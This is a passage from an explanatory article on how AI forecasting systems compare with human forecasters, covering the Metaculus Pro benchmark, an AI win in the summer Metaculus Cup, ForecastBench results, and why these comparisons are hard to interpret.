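| January–April 2026 | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) |

In the spring of 2025, the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. A year later, the gap was about 1% and no longer statistically significant. Metaculus warns that this does not establish a tie. The questions vary so much that confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 830 of them, rather than 99.

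The bots' scores didn't improve over the first four seasons, although the models behind them did. The Pros may have been improving too, perhaps with the help of AI. Metaculus also introduced multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and the bots did especially badly on those. A live contest keeps the human baseline current, but its results over time are hard to interpret if the questions change too.

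Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot, which the combined scores don't show. The bots therefore gained more from being combined. Cassi's bot came 14th on a joint list of individual Pros and bots, and a few months later Cassi's entry led the AI systems on ForecastBench. Cassi's system may have improved in between, but its rank also depended on which people it competed against and which questions were asked.

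Metaculus mentions no ban on the Pros using AI for research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The Pros are therefore probably closer to a present-day baseline of forecasters who use AI than to an unaided one, though nobody has measured how much AI helped them.

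In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten added an allowance for specialised forecasting software and estimated that the best systems scored about 31 points in July, against 36 for the Pros. If the systems gained 0.9 points a month, they would draw level around the end of the year. This assumes the Pros stay at 36, and the date would be later if they also improved.

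### The Cup that AI won

The Metaculus Cup is open to any person or AI system. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the summer Cup, and people took third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

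People were able to use AI, and they did. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, treats its system like another professional helping him. A person with the best AI should at least have tied with it by deferring to it, but Liang's rivals did not have Liang's bot. The result shows that private AI systems can beat people who use the AI available to them.

The Hindustan Times notes that the human competitors were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Luck also matters a lot in a Cup of around fifty questions. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. Partway through the summer, that bot was 40th, and only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such results "exhibition results". Still, three AI systems in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than one winner.

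The Cup also lets entrants revise their forecasts, and those who are closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. This gives a bot that checks the news all day an advantage over people who have less time to do so. ForecastBench takes one forecast per deadline and gives no credit for later revisions.

### Why one result does not settle the other

Taken at face value, ForecastBench suggests that the best AI systems of mid-2026 forecast about as well as a group of superforecasters did in July 2024, on yes-or-no questions that mostly resolved within months. That accuracy is enough for a company that would have been happy with the superforecasters' answers in 2024. An AI forecast now takes minutes and costs a few dollars, while a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

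The company can't infer that today's superforecasters have nothing to add, because nobody had retested them since July 2024 and any improvement since then is unknown. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the best AI score on ForecastBench rose by 2.4 index points. If superforecasters had gained just one point a year since July 2024 by using AI, they would have been two points above their old baseline by July 2026, and AI would have needed about ten more months to catch up.

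The live contests avoid that problem but don't replace a new test of superforecasters. Hatch points out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, who must have forecast on at least 100 questions on its site. The Pros' contest also ended in April, before some of the strongest AI entries on ForecastBench existed. AI could therefore have matched the superforecasters of 2024 while trailing a good team in 2026, or it could have passed both by now.

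Hatch has invited AI companies to a contest against superforecasters, with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring for both sides. The organisers would still have to decide whether the superforecasters could use AI. If they could, a narrow human win might show only that people know when to defer to AI. Including one group of superforecasters that uses AI and another that doesn't would show how people compare with AI both with and without its help.

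Even a clear AI win would apply only to the kind of question asked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI now equals or beats top people on traditional forecasting questions. But about a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts over decades remain almost untested. Both people and AI have also been poor at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts in which both underestimated how fast AI would improve.
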